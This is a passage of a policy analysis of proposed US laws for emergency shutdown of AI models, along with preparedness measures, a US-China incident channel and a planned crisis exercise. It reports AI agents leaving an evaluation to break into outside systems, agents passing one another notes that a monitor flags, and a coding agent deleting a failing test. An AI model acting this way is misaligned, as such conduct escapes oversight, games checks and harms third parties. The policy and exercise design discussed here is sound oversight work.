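The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running during the attack. A court might need months to decide.

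The bill also covers only companies that offer "such technology" to third parties. OpenAI sells access to many models, but agents in an internal evaluation may run on an unreleased one. The bill would still cover OpenAI if the phrase refers to a company's AI products in general, but the unreleased model would fall outside it if the phrase refers to each AI system separately. The definition refers to a system developed with a certain amount of computing power, which suggests the second, narrower reading.

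The department could probably fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Congress could fix it more reliably by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and by covering models in internal use. Without such changes, the law might not cover the companies' most advanced models until their release.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

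The same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with both problems. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

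| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Condition | An incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is imminent |
| What the order can stop | Running a model and access to it; training isn't mentioned | Development, deployment and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time |
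| Quickest challenge | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 |
| Penalty for defying it | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful |

A provisional order could take effect as soon as the company receives it. The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination to issue one, and could skip the usual warning if the danger were too close to allow time for it. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

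The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would still cover a version the company had overlooked, and running it would break the law.

The later steps are slower. If a company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, five days remain before the provisional order lapses on day 45. The Secretary must issue a final order with written findings in that time, or the model can go back into use. He can't repeat the provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This protects companies from endless temporary bans, but an overworked department might let a justified order lapse because it hadn't finished the paperwork.

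Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a company that claims to have met them. In June, Anthropic's customers had no published conditions. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners.

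Neither bill is close to becoming law in its current form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

Trahan is already rewriting her proposal. The original targeted laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

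*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI helps build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, so Trahan may not need his support in Congress, but a bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

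### Objections to emergency powers

A government could use these powers to help a company it favours. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let officials slow research everywhere else. The concern is plausible. Lau and colleagues describe how, in November, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors of the chip maker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did so.

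The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to prove his case at the hearing, tell Congress about an order within three days, and publish final orders, which companies can challenge in court. But the Secretary doesn't have to publish a provisional order, and courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final one. In a fast takeoff, a stopped company could lose a four-month lead in 12 days, well before day 45. It would be safer to limit an order to seven days unless a judge or a panel from outside the department approves an extension. Officials should also have to explain why the same evidence doesn't justify an order against other companies with similar models.

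Others may object that the triggers are vague. Read literally, the Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control clause covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, so a shutdown over a deleted test is unlikely, but the company would still have to report it. AI systems do such things often, and if companies reported every case, officials would struggle to find the serious ones. The department could set a minimum level of harm or access for reports, for example by counting only agents that reach a computer outside the company.

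An off switch could still make people feel safer than they are, because it can stop a model on the developer's own computers but not a copy that somebody has stolen or that a developer abroad has published. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu replies that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down even their own systems. That is a good reason to require an off switch, but the bill wouldn't require companies to practise using it, and OpenAI's slow shutdown in July suggests they need to.

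### What governments can prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because AI would otherwise outpace ordinary policymaking. They want governments to decide early what a company must show before it continues automated research. The requirements might include good monitoring, wider consultation, or a limit on how much capabilities may rise within a given period.

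Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data-centre operators agree on ways to carry out a decision to pause particular research workloads. This could be especially useful when a company rents its chips, since the operator could cut off a workload even if the company's own controls failed. The operator would need to know beforehand which workloads run hospital software and which train the next model.

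They also recommend emergency plans for crises such as sudden unemployment, conflict between states and loss of control over AI. A plan for loss of control could contain a draft order with blanks for the model's name, the evidence and the restrictions. Lawyers could argue about the wording now, and in an emergency they would only have to check what went into the blanks. Governments might also use AI to speed up their work, but officials would need the same protections against rubber-stamping as company reviewers.

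Some preparations take years. Governments have to develop medical defences against biological attacks before an attacker has the weapon. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and want citizens to have AI tools for detecting and challenging abuses.

Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its leaders. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus's members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress's response. They could get answers quickly, but the caucus has no authority to issue orders.

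### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI incident in one country could look like an attack from another. If agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing might suspect that someone had ordered it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on how to report early warning signs.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced such a channel with China and a broader dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November. An announcement doesn't establish who answers at night, what counts as an incident or how soon each side must report one.

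The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an encouraging precedent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the two governments set up the hotline the following year. But leaders in 1962 knew what their own forces were meant to be doing. In an AI incident, a government may not know that a company's agents were responsible until the company tells it. After OpenAI learned of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, it took at least ten days to tell Australia, and a hotline between governments would not have shortened that delay. In their first message, officials may have to say that they don't yet know the cause and have stopped the systems they suspect.

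### What exercises have found

Governments can rehearse such decisions. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run war games about an intelligence explosion, and cite three existing examples.

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies through several years of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by four people involved in the game, reviews 43 sessions held over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the imagined world less stable, and good outcomes usually required rivals to cooperate. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were fragile. The findings rest largely on what the facilitators observed, so they are better evidence of recurring problems than of how often each would occur.

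*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises held while it was being written. Players take roles such as the president, the head of an AI company or the AI systems themselves. The exercises helped the writers imagine how each side might respond, so they aren't independent evidence that the scenario is likely.

Players in RAND's Infinite Potential series act as senior American security officials in a sudden crisis. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, they face attacks from an unknown source. They have to consider a hostile state, criminals and an AI out of control, and the right response to one could be disastrous if the attacker is another. A retaliatory strike, for example, would be pointless against a runaway AI and might start a war.

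Role-play is good at exposing practical gaps. If two players each think the other has the authority to sign an order, the organisers have found a gap worth knowing about, whether or not the scenario is realistic. Role-play is much less useful for estimating probabilities. If something never happened in 43 independent games, it could still happen in up to about 7 per cent of such games, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The games also share rules and facilitators, so they aren't fully independent. The rules contain guesses about how fast AI improves, so a fast takeoff in the game doesn't show that one would happen in reality.

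Players also know that nobody will die and that they won't lose their jobs. In an afternoon's game they can announce that they have shut down a model without finding every copy or drafting an order that would survive a court challenge. Those steps took days in 2026, so an exercise meant to measure response time has to make people carry them out.

### A two-week exercise

The following exercise would run in real time, with officials and company staff working from their own desks. A small group of controllers would supply the events. Each day represents ten days of progress at today's pace, so the controllers update the model's test scores every morning. Harmless programs stand in for the model, and the company has to actually stop them.

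| Day | Event | What it tests | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | A monitor flags agents leaving notes for one another | Whether staff tell the manager in charge | The run stops after 24 hours |
| 2 | An employee reports the notes to the government | Whether an official reads the report that day | The duty officer calls the company |
| 3 | The model doubles its score on a hacking test | Whether staff connect the score with the notes | The company withdraws the agents' tools |
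| 4 | The 72-hour report is due | Whether it arrives, and what it leaves out | The agency demands the original logs |
| 5, Friday | An evaluator puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, the company at 1 | Whose estimate counts | The higher estimate applies |
| 6, Saturday | Agents disrupt a mock hospital supplier, and the official who signs orders can't be reached | The 24-hour warning and the list of deputies | The first available deputy signs |
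| 7, Sunday | A five-day emergency order takes effect | How long the company needs to stop every copy | The data-centre operator cuts off the rest |
| 8, Monday | Hospitals ask to keep a patching tool based on the model | How officials handle exceptions | An earlier version replaces it |
| 9 | A second panel gets the same evidence, but under the name of a company the government favours | Whether officials treat companies equally | The panel's silence counts as a refusal to act |
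| 10 | A foreign government asks whether the disruption was an attack | What officials may disclose, and who replies | A prepared message goes out after an hour |
| 11 | An AI-written briefing with a planted error recommends lifting the order | Whether officials check the evidence | The order stays in force |
| 12, Friday | The order expires at noon | Whether officials can justify a renewal in time | Only small models in secured systems restart |
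| 13, Saturday | An outside team tries to escape from the repaired test environment | Whether anyone can test the restart condition | The largest run stays stopped |
| 14, Sunday | The company asks to resume the largest run | Whether the people named in the plan can agree | The run stays stopped for another week |

Officials in an exercise should use only the powers they have on the day it is held. In the United States, they would have to find out during the first weekend of the scenario whether an export-control order could stop a company from using a model internally if only its American staff were using it. A second group could work through the same events with the powers in the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could compare how long each group took.

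The controllers record when people noticed each event, understood it, decided and acted. They should set targets before the exercise starts, such as 24 hours from Saturday's disruption to confirmation that every copy has stopped. They also have to keep some decision-makers out of reach, because otherwise somebody will always decide and the default actions will go untested. The controllers can tell participants that an exercise will take place in the next three months, but not when. Every message needs a clear label so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack.

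One exercise tests each default action only once. If the list of deputies fails one time in five, it has an 80 per cent chance of working during the exercise and appearing reliable. Agencies can easily repeat this test by calling the deputies on a random night each month. Over a year, the calls would have a 93 per cent chance of exposing the fault.
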